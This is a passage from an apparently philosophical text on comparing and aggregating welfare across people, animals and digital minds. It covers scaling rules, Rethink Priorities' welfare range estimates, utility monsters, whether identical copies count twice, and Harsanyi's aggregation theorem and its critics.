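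Sen (1999) thought that we often need only rough comparisons of people's welfare. In his Nobel lecture, he gave the example of the emperor Nero and the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans combined lost, even if we can't match his units of welfare precisely with theirs.

Suppose one of Bob's units is worth between half and twice as much as one of Ann's. If Ann gains 10 of her units from a change and Bob loses 3 of his, his loss is worth between 1.5 and 6 of her units, so the change is an improvement at every rate in the range. If Bob loses 8 units instead, his loss is worth between 4 and 16 of hers, and we can't say whether the change is an improvement.

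This is a good reply to anyone who thinks comparisons are worthless unless they are exact. It is less helpful in long-run comparisons where the range is very wide. If a unit of an engineered being's welfare could be worth anything from a thousandth to a thousand times as much as one of ours, most comparisons with Small will remain open.

### Giving everyone the same scale

One way to get units from preferences alone is to score each person's best outcome at 1 and their worst at 0, then add up everyone's scores for each outcome. Economists call this relative utilitarianism, and the scaling is often called the zero-one rule. Ann's scores for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.6 and 0, and Bob's become 0, 0.8 and 1. A related method gives each person's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. We subtract each person's average from their scores and divide by their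 standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If we give the three outcomes equal weight, the standard deviation is about 41.1 for Ann and 4.3 for Bob.

| Method | Total for X | Total for Y | Total for Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 100 | 68 | 10 | X |
| Zero-one scaling | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | Y |
| Variance scaling | −0.25 | 0.63 | −0.37 | Y |

Y wins under both kinds of scaling because it is fairly good for both Ann and Bob. The raw scores favour X because Ann's numbers are much larger than Bob's. Scaling corrects a mistake if her numbers are larger only because we chose a smaller unit for her, but it hides a real difference if her welfare does vary ten times as much as Bob's across these outcomes.

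Karni and Weymark (2023), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend the zero-one rule with a principle of impartiality. If two people disagree about a pair of options, their preferences are equally strong on the zero-one scale, and everyone else is indifferent, then the two options are equally good. They show that this principle, together with standard assumptions about gambles and unanimous preferences, leads to adding up zero-one scores.

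They openly treat the choice of scale as a value judgement, and they think it should make no difference whether one person is more sensitive than another. That principle is reasonable for a vote, where we want everyone to have the same influence, but strange for judging how good an outcome is. Suppose our only two options are to save Ann's life or cure Bob's headache. The scale puts each person's preferred outcome at 1 and the other at 0, so Bob's headache counts as much as Ann's death.

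We can avoid this by using a longer list of outcomes, but then the results depend on what we put on the list. Suppose we add an option W, which Ann scores at 50 and Bob scores at −90. They both prefer Y to W. But Bob's worst score is now −90, so his rescaled scores for X, Y and Z become 0.9, 0.98 and 1. X now wins, with a total of 1.9 to Y's 1.58. Adding W also makes X win under variance scaling. Adding an option that nobody would choose has therefore reversed the order of X and Y, much as moving B to the bottom of one voter's list did under the Borda count.

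If we list every possible outcome, we don't have to choose which ones to include. But some people may have no best possible outcome, because they would always prefer a slightly longer life, so for them no outcome could be scored 1.

Variance scaling gives more weight to preferences that concern only a few outcomes. Suppose that, of ten equally likely outcomes, Cara scores nine at 1 and one at 0, while Dan scores five at 1 and five at 0. The zero-one rule gives a move from 0 to 1 the same value for both of them. Cara's standard deviation is 0.3 and Dan's is 0.5, so under variance scaling the same move is worth about 3.3 for Cara and 2 for Dan.

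Owen Cotton-Barratt defended variance scaling in 2013 as a way of giving everyone an equal say. It depends less on a single extreme score than the zero-one rule does, but it requires us to decide how likely each outcome is, or how much weight to give it. Like the zero-one rule, it assumes that giving each person an equal say makes a comparison fair.

Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied, and that the rule is unfair. He concluded that welfare can't be preference satisfaction. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman hasn't shown the rule is the only way, and that his argument, if it worked, might also undermine other plausible accounts of welfare.

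### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi instead proposed asking people which lives they would prefer to have, including other people's lives with those people's tastes. Philosophers call these extended preferences. Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, describes the options as pairs (x; i), meaning the life of individual i in outcome x. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. If Makena would prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish, she has ranked a life of hers against a life of his. We could also use her choices between gambles over such lives to measure how large the differences are.

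It isn't clear what it would mean for Makena to prefer being herself to being Laurence, because she can't make sense of an outcome in which she is a different person. Adler therefore treats her extended preference as a judgement that she is better off than Laurence. But this doesn't help a preference theorist, who wanted to explain such judgements with preferences. Voorhoeve suggests that we imagine Makena has forgotten who she is, and ask which life she would rather discover is hers.

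Greaves and Lederman think there is a simpler answer. David Lewis described a madman called Heimson who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that nobody named Heimson is Hume and still believe that he himself is. In the same way, Makena can have a preference about being Laurence without having one about an impossible world in which Makena is Laurence. She can have this preference while knowing who she is, because people often prefer things they know to be false, such as being well when they are ill.

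This seems to make sense of extended preferences, but people may still disagree about whose life is better. Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences if they were rational and fully informed. Greaves and Lederman reject this. It seems that an artist and a banker who both knew all the facts could still disagree about whether a struggling artist has a better life than a rich banker.

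Adler allows people to differ. He collects the utility functions that represent everyone's informed extended preferences in a set U, and counts one life as at least as good as another only if they all agree:

(x; i) is at least as good as (y; j) if and only if u(x; i) ≥ u(y; j) for every u in U.

If even one person would rather be the struggling artist and another would rather be the banker, neither life is better, and the two aren't equally good either. Adler uses a similar rule for differences between lives, so we can compare two gains only when everyone agrees which is larger.

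Greaves and Lederman argue that any version of the method leads to one of three problems. If we average people's extended preferences, we might conclude that fish is better for Makena because most people would prefer her life with fish, even though she prefers meat. If we require agreement, we may be unable to compare a huge number of lives. If we try to avoid both problems, the connection between preferences and welfare becomes holistic, and judgements about particular lives have no firm foundation in particular preferences.

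The second problem is the easiest to tolerate, because people might still agree about the comparisons that matter most. Almost everyone would rather be a healthy child than a child dying of malaria. But we can't expect much agreement about whether to be a person in Small or a being in Designed.

### How strongly it feels

A hedonist can say that Ann gains more than Bob if her experience improves more than his, without asking whether anyone would prefer another person's life. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring such gains in units of the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. If Ann can notice 100 steps between her worst and best experiences and Bob only 10, her range is ten times as wide as his. Karni and Weymark note that later economists have used these just-noticeable differences to justify adding up utilities with different weights for different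 people.

Edgeworth's measure assumes that the smallest noticeable step in pleasure feels equally large to everyone, which doesn't seem right. A wine taster may notice fifty degrees of pleasure between a poor wine and a good one, while someone else may notice only two states, being calm and being on fire. The measure gives the wine taster the wider range, even though being on fire is much worse than drinking poor wine.

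We could instead look in the brain for whatever makes an experience intense. If the same kinds of brain activity accompany severe pain in Ann and Bob, we have some reason to think their pains are similar. This is more promising for two people than for a person and an octopus, whose nervous systems have evolved separately for more than 500 million years. Without a theory of what makes pain intense, we don't know which differences in the brain matter.

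### Other species

Zero-one scaling gives every being a range of 1, so the difference between the best and worst lives counts as much for a bee as for a human. If we compare felt intensity instead, the bee's range might be much narrower. *Welfare Range Estimates*, published in 2023 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tries to measure these ranges for eleven farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given time.

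The researchers assumed hedonism and gave equal amounts of welfare equal weight in every species. Since they couldn't measure the intensity of an animal's pleasure or pain directly, they started from theories of what these feelings are for, such as learning and weighing options against one another. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 100 traits that might indicate the richness of an animal's feelings, decisions and representations of the world. They used several models to turn the traits into ranges and combined the results in simulations.

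They also adjusted for how quickly each species may experience time, using as evidence the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. They gave about a 70% chance that species' rates of experience differ in morally relevant ways, and about a 40% chance that the flicker rate roughly tracks the rate of experience. Finally, they reduced each estimate, measured against a human range of 1, to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

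| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The median for chickens measures how good or bad a moment can be for a chicken compared with a human. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because lives also differ in length. An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has one sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

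The figures are more useful for judging reforms. Suppose that the average caged hen is halfway from neutral to the worst welfare a hen can experience, and that the average hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way. If a hen's welfare range is 0.332 of a human's and both ranges are symmetrical around zero, the change is worth about 0.083 of a year of healthy human life per hen per year. Keeping 12 hens out of cages for a year would then do as much good as one year of healthy human life. Using the 5th-percentile estimate of a hen's range, it would take 2,000 hens, and using the 95th, it would take 5.

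Whether a welfare range is symmetric around zero also matters. On a scale where a human's range runs from −50 to 50, suppose one hen's range runs from −9 to 1 and another's from −5 to 5. The two hens' ranges are equally wide, but raising a hen's welfare by a quarter of the negative part of her range does almost twice as much good for the first hen (2.25 units) as for the second (1.25 units).

A simpler method is to count neurons. Humans have about 86 billion, chickens about 220 million and honeybees about 1 million, so a chicken's range would be about 1/390 of a human's and a bee's about 1/86,000. Rethink Priorities included neuron counts in one of its models but rejected using them as the only measure. Without that model, the 5th percentile of the pig estimate rises from 0.005 to 0.20.

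Neuron counts are easy to compare across species, but it isn't clear that they measure how intensely an animal can feel. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, most of them in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. If every neuron counted equally, an elephant could suffer about three times as intensely as a human. We could count only the neurons involved in pain and pleasure, but we would have to know which those are, and why having more of them makes a feeling stronger and not just more detailed.

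The list of traits has a similar weakness, because we can know that an animal learns, weighs options and looks after its young without knowing how much anything hurts it. Counting traits also tends to produce moderate ratios. If we scored animals by the share of 100 human traits they have, an animal with 10 of them would get 0.1, even if its strongest pain were a ten-thousandth as intense as ours. Rethink Priorities used several more complicated models, but it also recorded most traits as either present or absent, and it accepts that this is crude.

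The evidence is thinnest for the traits that matter most. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that many of the least understood traits are emotional ones. It also reports that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, which suggests that the estimates may be too high. Rethink Priorities accepts that this is a good objection, but replies that it treated missing data as evidence for lower ranges. It also finds its result that bees have a wider range than salmon implausible, but kept it because it had no principled way to change it.

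Critics may also reject hedonism. Rethink Priorities thinks this would reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds at most, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most other accounts of welfare. That limit is plausible for a caged chicken, but less plausible if the best human lives contain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that are worth far more than any pleasure.

The researchers call the figures placeholders. Their ranges are too wide to establish that a pig matters half as much as a person at a given moment, but they do make it hard to justify giving a pig's suffering almost zero weight without an argument.

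### Utility monsters

No animal's median is above 1, but a being could in principle have a far wider welfare range than ours. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gains enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. If a loaf of bread gives a person one unit of welfare and the monster 1,000, giving the monster all the bread produces the largest total, even if everyone else starves.

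Robbins's Brahmin claimed to be a mild version of Nozick's utility monster. We reject his claim because we have no evidence for it, but we couldn't give that reply to a being that really did gain 1,000 times as much. Parfit doubted that we can imagine a life millions of times better than ours, so our reaction to Nozick's example may be unreliable. Zero-one scaling prevents utility monsters by capping everyone's score at 1, but it leaves out how much the monster gains, just as it left out the difference between a death and a headache.

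Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds may one day be "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare. Such a mind might run much faster than a brain, cost very little to run, have stronger pleasures than ours, or have strong wants that are cheap to satisfy. For example, suppose a digital mind ran at 1,000 times human speed, cost as much to run as a person costs to support, and had experiences as good as a person's. The same money would then buy 1,000 times as much welfare.

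Nozick's utility monster had to have almost unimaginable experiences. Digital minds with ordinary good lives could have the same effect if there were enough of them, and their numbers could grow quickly because copying software is much faster than raising a child. So Parfit's doubt about imagining a single superb life doesn't apply to them.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the largest total welfare would find the compromise about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find the compromise at least 90% as good as keeping everything, if digital minds made the world so rich that 0.01% was an enormous fortune.

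The compromise makes the conflict much less serious in practice, provided people can agree on it and keep to it. It doesn't change the ranking, since the total is still slightly higher if humans get nothing. It also assumes that the digital minds have welfare. We infer that pigs feel pain partly because their brains resemble ours and we share ancestors with them. A program that says it is in pain may do so because people designed or trained it to say so, which makes its reports weaker evidence of pain.

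### Do identical copies count twice?

Even if we knew how much welfare a digital mind had, we would still have to decide how many minds there were. Suppose two computers run the same program with the same inputs, so that two copies of a mind go through exactly the same states. We could count two experiences, because two computers produce them, or one experience that happens in two places.

Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. If the universe is large enough, beings exactly like us may be having almost every possible human experience somewhere. If exact copies counted only once, torturing someone would then add no suffering to the world, because the same suffering would exist elsewhere anyway. That is very hard to believe. It also seems wrong that a person in agony should matter less because someone on a distant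 planet is in exactly the same agony.

But counting two computers as two minds also causes problems. Suppose an engineer makes a computer more reliable by duplicating every component, so that two sets of circuits carry out each step. If she connects the sets at every step, there seems to be one mind, and if she separates them completely, there seem to be two. She could remove the connections one at a time, and it is hard to believe that cutting one particular wire creates a new mind. Bostrom concluded that the number of identical experiences can be fractional, such as one and a half. This avoids a sudden jump, but it makes the amount of welfare in a future depend partly on how engineers wire their machines.

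The choice can reverse the ranking of two futures. Suppose the 100 billion beings in Designed are digital, with 1,000 copies of each of 100 million different minds. All copies of a mind have the same inputs and go through the same states. We can use the preference theorist's figures for both futures and assume that nobody in Small has an identical copy.

| Counting rule | Small, total | Designed, total | Higher total |
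|---|---|---|---|
| Every running copy counts | 800 billion | 9,000 billion | Designed |
| Identical copies count once | 800 billion | 9 billion | Small |

Someone who isn't sure which rule is right might weight the totals by how likely she thinks each rule is. If she gives a 10% probability to the rule that every copy counts, the expected total for Designed is about 908 billion, still higher than the total for Small. The break-even probability is about 9%. Because there are so many copies, even a small chance that they count separately can be enough to rank Designed above Small.

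The copies would count separately under either rule once they had different experiences. Under the rule that identical copies count once, showing each copy a different picture could raise the total for Designed from 9 billion to 9,000 billion without improving any copy's life.

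## Why add welfare up: Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

All these totals depend on the assumption that we should add welfare up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, tried to justify it. His main argument concerns risk, and none of its premises mentions a sum. It applies only when the same people exist in every outcome, so we can't use it by itself to compare Small with Large.

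### Utility from gambles

According to expected utility theory, a ranking of gambles should be complete and transitive, just as we want a ranking of outcomes to be. It should also meet two further conditions:

1. Independence: if one gamble is better than another, it is still better when we mix the same chance of some third gamble into both.
2. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B when the chance of A is small enough.

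John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a ranking meets conditions like these, we can give every outcome a utility so that the better gamble always has the higher expected utility. We find a gamble's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

We can score fruit for Ann as we scored careers for Paul. If she likes bananas best and coconuts least, a banana gets 1 and a coconut gets 0. Suppose an apple gets 0.6 and a pear gets 0.2. To score a coin toss between an apple and a pear, we can replace the apple with a 60% chance of a banana and the pear with a 20% chance, with a coconut otherwise, since these are equally good for her. The toss then gives her a 40% chance of a banana, because half of 60% plus half of 20% is 40%. Its utility is therefore 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2.

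### Ann, Bob and the fruit

Harsanyi assumed that the conditions of expected utility theory hold both for what is better for each person and for what is better overall. He connected the two with a Pareto condition, under which a gamble that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. Piller accepts a similar principle for outcomes, but Harsanyi needed it for gambles too.

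The theorem is that if all these assumptions hold, overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, there are positive weights w₁ to wₙ such that the better gamble is always the one with the higher expected value of

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with a case in which we divide fruit between Ann and Bob. Bob also likes bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is s. We also need a moral scale, on which it is worth 1 to give both of them bananas and 0 to give both of them coconuts. The question is how high on this scale to put the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. Call its value x, and consider two gambles on a fair coin:

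| Coin | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut |
| Tails | Both get coconuts | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall.

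The first gamble is easy to score. It gives an even chance of x or 0, so its value is 0.5x.

To score the second gamble, we start with heads, where Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. For Ann, the apple is exactly as good as a gamble with probability a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Since Bob gets a coconut either way, by the Pareto condition we can swap the apple for that gamble without making things better or worse overall. Let w be the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. After the swap, heads gives an outcome worth w with probability a and an outcome worth 0 otherwise, so heads is worth aw. By the same reasoning, tails is worth sv, where v is the moral value of giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut.

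The second gamble is therefore worth 0.5aw + 0.5sv. Since the two gambles are equally good, 0.5x = 0.5aw + 0.5sv, and so

x = aw + sv

For example, if a = 0.6, s = 0.8, and w and v are both 0.5, then x = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. We reached this sum without assuming that we should add one person's good to another's.

The theorem doesn't tell us what the weights are. If both get bananas, a and s are both 1 and the total must be 1, so w and v must add up to 1. But w could be 0.9 and v 0.1, which would make Ann's fruit matter far more than Bob's. Harsanyi originally assumed only that gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. d'Aspremont and Mongin note in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that some weights could then be zero or negative, so helping someone might make an outcome worse. The stronger Pareto condition rules out zero and negative weights.

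Equal weights require impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. If a banana gives Ann and Bob the same level of welfare, and so does a coconut, then w and v must both be 0.5. This step requires comparing different people's welfare. Harsanyi thought that even those who doubt such comparisons must act as if they made them, because they can't avoid giving each person some weight.

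The theorem lets us rank many outcomes that the Pareto condition leaves open. One example is the change to Small that raised half the people from 80 to 90 and lowered the other half to 79. If utility equals welfare and everyone has the same weight, this is an improvement, because the gains total 50 billion and the losses 5 billion. The online post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposes the theorem as a guide to combining humanity's extrapolated wishes.

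### The impartial observer and the measuring rod

Harsanyi also argued for adding utilities by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, the same test that the landowner with 99 tenants applied to her taxes. Suppose the observer has an even chance of being Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry, and would have that person's tastes. This gamble is worth half of Ann's utility plus half of Bob's. If the best outcome is the one such an observer would choose, we should again add utilities.

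Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds gaps in this argument. Harsanyi moved from impartiality to ignorance of who one will be, and from ignorance to equal probabilities, but neither step is required. Knowing nothing about which of two people you will be doesn't imply that you have a half chance of being each. Rawls refused to use probabilities here and held that people behind such a veil of ignorance would protect the worst-off position, so they would prefer two people to have welfare of 4 and 4 rather than 9 and 1.

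Mongin also points out that if observers disagree about which lives are better, as the artist and the banker might, each will get a different sum. The economist William Vickrey had published a similar argument in 1945, in which people choose an economy to join without knowing which of its incomes they will get. Vickrey's observer keeps his own tastes and his own attitude to risk, so everyone reaches the same ranking only if they all have the same attitude to risk.

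McCarthy thinks the veil is a distraction. A rational and self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone will rank gambles in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, so we may as well examine those conditions directly. The veil also makes it impossible to value equality for its own sake, because the person behind it wants only to get a good life and has no reason to care whether other people's lives are equally good.

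A third argument, which Marcus Fleming published in 1952 and Harsanyi took up, relies on separability instead of probability. Separability means that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. We pick a small benefit to Ann as the unit, find a benefit to Bob that would be exactly as good overall, then find the next such benefit to Bob, and so on. If everything Bob has divides into five of these steps, his utility is 5. If Ann has three steps and a third person, Cat, has four, the outcome is worth 12. Without separability, this method would fail because the size of Bob's steps might depend on how much Cat had.

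People who value equality will reject separability. They may think Ann's welfare level of 4 matters much more if everyone else is at 10 than if everyone else is also at 4.

### Is utility the same as welfare?

Classical utilitarians add up welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities, which represent how good gambles are for people. Sen objected that welfare and utility may be different quantities. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is only about order. Their utilities are a convenient way to represent a ranking of gambles, but other numbers would represent the same ranking. Convenience alone is therefore no reason to think that a utility of 10 means twice as much welfare as a utility of 5.

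We can see the problem by giving two people welfare of 5 each, or giving one of them 10 and the other 0. The sum of welfare is 10 either way. But the sum of utility depends on how utility is related to welfare:

| If utility is | Total for (5, 5) | Total for (10, 0) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to welfare | 10 | 10 | Equally good |
| The square root of welfare | 4.47 | 3.16 | (5, 5) |
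| The square of welfare | 50 | 100 | (10, 0) |

All three rows are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, and only the first is utilitarian. Sen was right that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism.

Harsanyi's theorem does, however, link how we evaluate risk to how we evaluate inequality. Suppose Ann can have either welfare of 5 for certain or a coin toss for 10 or 0. If utility equals welfare, the two options are equally good for her. If utility is the square root of welfare, the certain option is better, because its utility is 2.24 and the expected utility of the toss is only 1.58. So given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, if the certain 5 is better for Ann than the toss, it is also better for Ann and Bob to have 5 each than for one to have 10 and the other 0.

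Getting from the theorem to utilitarianism requires a further premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. It holds that one gamble is at least as good for someone as another if and only if it gives her at least as much expected welfare. Utility must then increase linearly with welfare, so adding up utilities ranks outcomes the same way as adding up welfare.

Broome admits that the hypothesis looks implausible at first. Suppose Ann will have a good life with welfare of 50, and we can toss a coin that will either raise this to 101 or reduce it to 0. The hypothesis implies that the toss is better for her, because her expected welfare would be 50.5. Many people would think she should keep the life she has.

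Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence of risk neutrality about welfare. Combined with impartiality, the theorem implies that the same attitude to risk in welfare is correct for everyone. They find this hard to believe, but if we must pick one attitude for everyone, neutrality looks less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. This defence is fairly weak, because if a common attitude to risk is hard to believe, we might instead doubt the premises that imply it.

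A more ambitious reply is that welfare has no fixed quantities that utilities could fail to match. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, argues that words like "well-being" don't pick out one precise quantity. She has compared this to sizing boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could refer to height, surface area or volume. If it is similarly unclear what "twice as much welfare" means, we can use the utilities to settle its meaning, and Bernoulli's hypothesis becomes true by definition.

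This reply works better for some accounts of welfare than for others. A preference theorist may be able to measure welfare only by asking which gambles people would accept. But a hedonist who measures pleasure by its intensity and duration already has a scale. Someone could have to choose between 40 equally pleasant years for certain and an even chance of 80 such years or none. The hedonist can say that both options offer the same expected amount of pleasure and still wonder whether they are equally good, so for her the hypothesis is a claim that could be false.

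McCarthy, who accepts the hypothesis, thinks it hardly matters whether we call the result utilitarianism. If we know which gambles are better for each person, and we accept the theorem's premises and impartiality, we know which outcomes are better overall. But we first have to decide whether 40 certain years are better for someone than a coin toss for 80, which means weighing gains against losses. So some of the difficulty of adding across people becomes a difficulty in judging what is good for one person.

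### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Before adding up welfare, they apply a function to each person's welfare that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. With the square root, a gain of 3 units that takes one person from 1 to 4 does as much good as a gain of 7 units that takes another from 9 to 16, because each adds 1 to the total.

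Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. If Ann's welfare is 10 and Bob's is 5, lowering Ann's to 5 benefits nobody, yet an egalitarian has to say that the outcome is better in one respect. Prioritarians avoid this levelling-down objection because the extra weight they give Bob's welfare depends only on how low it is, not on how it compares with Ann's.

If utility is the square root of welfare, Harsanyi's theorem leads to prioritarianism. But then the extra concern for the worse off just reflects what is good for each person under risk. Some prioritarians want to give the worse off further priority, which conflicts with the Pareto condition.

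McCarthy's example has only one person. She can have a utility of 1 for certain or toss a coin for 2 or 0. The two options are equally good for her, because we built her utilities from gambles of this kind. McCarthy thinks a true prioritarian should still say that the certainty is better overall. If we raise the prize to 2.5, the toss is better for her than the certainty, since its expected utility is 1.25. But if we take square roots of the utilities before averaging, the toss scores 0.79 and the certainty scores 1, so the toss would be worse overall even though it is better for the only person there is.

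Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve find results like this absurd, while Parfit defended them. McCarthy objects that they are needlessly complicated. We could get the same overall ranking by saying that the certainty is better for her, and then we wouldn't need one standard for her good and another for the good of a world that contains only her. That seems right to me for a single person, and it suggests that prioritarians do better to revise their view of what is good for people under risk than to reject the Pareto condition here.

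### The fair coin

Other critics think that adding up welfare leaves out fairness and equality. McCarthy sets out three gambles, based on examples by Peter Diamond and Roger Myerson. The first number in each cell is Ann's utility and the second is Bob's.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Same fate | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fair coin | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ann regardless | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The expected total is 1 in every row, so with equal weights all three gambles are equally good. Diamond objected that the fair coin is better than giving Ann the benefit for certain, because the coin gives Bob a chance. His view conflicts with independence, which implies that if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the benefit, it shouldn't matter which of them gets it on tails.

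Harsanyi's defenders can say that being denied a fair chance is bad for Bob. If so, he should get less than 0 in the last row, and the fair coin has the higher total. But if Bob never learns how we decided, it is less obvious that he is worse off, and someone may still think we treated him unfairly.

Myerson's example is a problem for the Pareto condition instead. In each of the first two rows, Ann and Bob both have an even chance of 1 or 0, so the two gambles are equally good for each of them. But the first is certain to produce equality and the second inequality. Anyone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first, and so must give up the Pareto condition for gambles.

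### Agreeing to a gamble

We also have reason to doubt that condition, even if we don't value equality. Suppose Ann and Bob can have welfare of 5 each, or we can toss a coin that will leave one with 11 and the other with 0. If we go by expected welfare, the toss is better for both, since each can expect 5.5. But we know that one of them will end up with 0 and would have been better off with 5. They both favour the toss only because neither knows who will lose.

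Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several writers, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Matthew Adler, who accept the Pareto condition for outcomes but reject it for gambles. This lets them give extra weight to the person who will lose, whoever that turns out to be. But they may then have to refuse a gamble that is, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, in everyone's interest.

People can also agree on a gamble because they hold different beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 5 and want to make a bet that leaves the winner with 9 and the loser with 0. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 8.1. The bet is better for both if we judge it by their own beliefs. But whoever wins, the total falls from 10 to 9, and one of them is left with nothing.

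McCarthy calls this an apparent pathology of applying the Pareto condition to people's own probabilities. If we judged every gamble by one set of probabilities, Ann and Bob couldn't both be 90% likely to win, so the problem here would go away. But someone has to decide whose beliefs to use. On the safest reading, Harsanyi's theorem assumes that this choice has already been made.

### Many headaches and one life

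If we add up welfare, enough headaches can outweigh a death. Many people find this unacceptable no matter how many headaches there are, but it is hard to avoid if Harsanyi's premises are true.

Suppose ten million people are about to have a headache, and that death would be five million times as bad for each of them as a headache. A drug would prevent all the headaches but kill one person at random. Each person's risk of death is one in ten million, which is as bad as half a headache, so the drug is better for everyone. The Pareto condition then implies that the drug is better overall. Impartiality implies that it makes no difference who dies, so all the possible results of using the drug are equally good. One death must therefore be better than ten million headaches.

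We could try to block the argument by rejecting continuity and saying that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking to avoid a headache. McCarthy thinks continuity is a substantive claim, not just a technical one, since it is reasonable to doubt that a slightly better life is worth any risk of ending up enslaved or in severe pain for many years. But continuity is much harder to doubt for headaches, because people drive to the pharmacy for painkillers and could die on the way. It seems more natural to reject the Pareto condition for gambles, on the ground that one person will certainly die.

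Rawls's complaint that the loser and the gainer are different people is known as the separateness of persons. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, imagines parents who could get their child's painful disability treated by moving to the city, where the child would lose friends and the pleasures of nature. They can simply ask whether the child would gain more than it lost. The choice is less simple if a healthy sibling would bear those losses instead.

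C. S. Lewis went further, arguing in 1940 that if two people each have a toothache, nobody feels twice the pain, so the worst that one person can suffer is all the suffering there can ever be. That can't be right as a way of ranking outcomes, because it is surely better to cure both toothaches than only one.

A more moderate view, limited aggregation, allows us to add up harms only when they are close enough in seriousness to the worst harm at stake. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, quotes a case by T. M. Scanlon that makes this view attractive. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, getting extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should do so at once, however many millions are watching. On limited aggregation,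 the viewers' disappointment is too slight to count against Jones's pain, but a large number of broken legs might outweigh a lost leg.

But small steps can connect a slight harm to a terrible one. Suppose a thousand headaches are worse than one day-long migraine, a thousand migraines are worse than a broken leg, a thousand broken legs are worse than a lost leg, and a thousand lost legs are worse than a death. Each pair seems close enough to compare. If we can replace each harm with a thousand of the next milder one, and "worse than" is transitive, then a trillion headaches, one for each person in Large, are worse than a death.

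Scanlon and Voorhoeve have proposed views that give up transitivity. Giving it up is a smaller problem for a theory of what we ought to do, which was Scanlon's question, than for a ranking of outcomes. We may owe it to Jones to rescue him even if disappointing a very large number of viewers would make the outcome worse.

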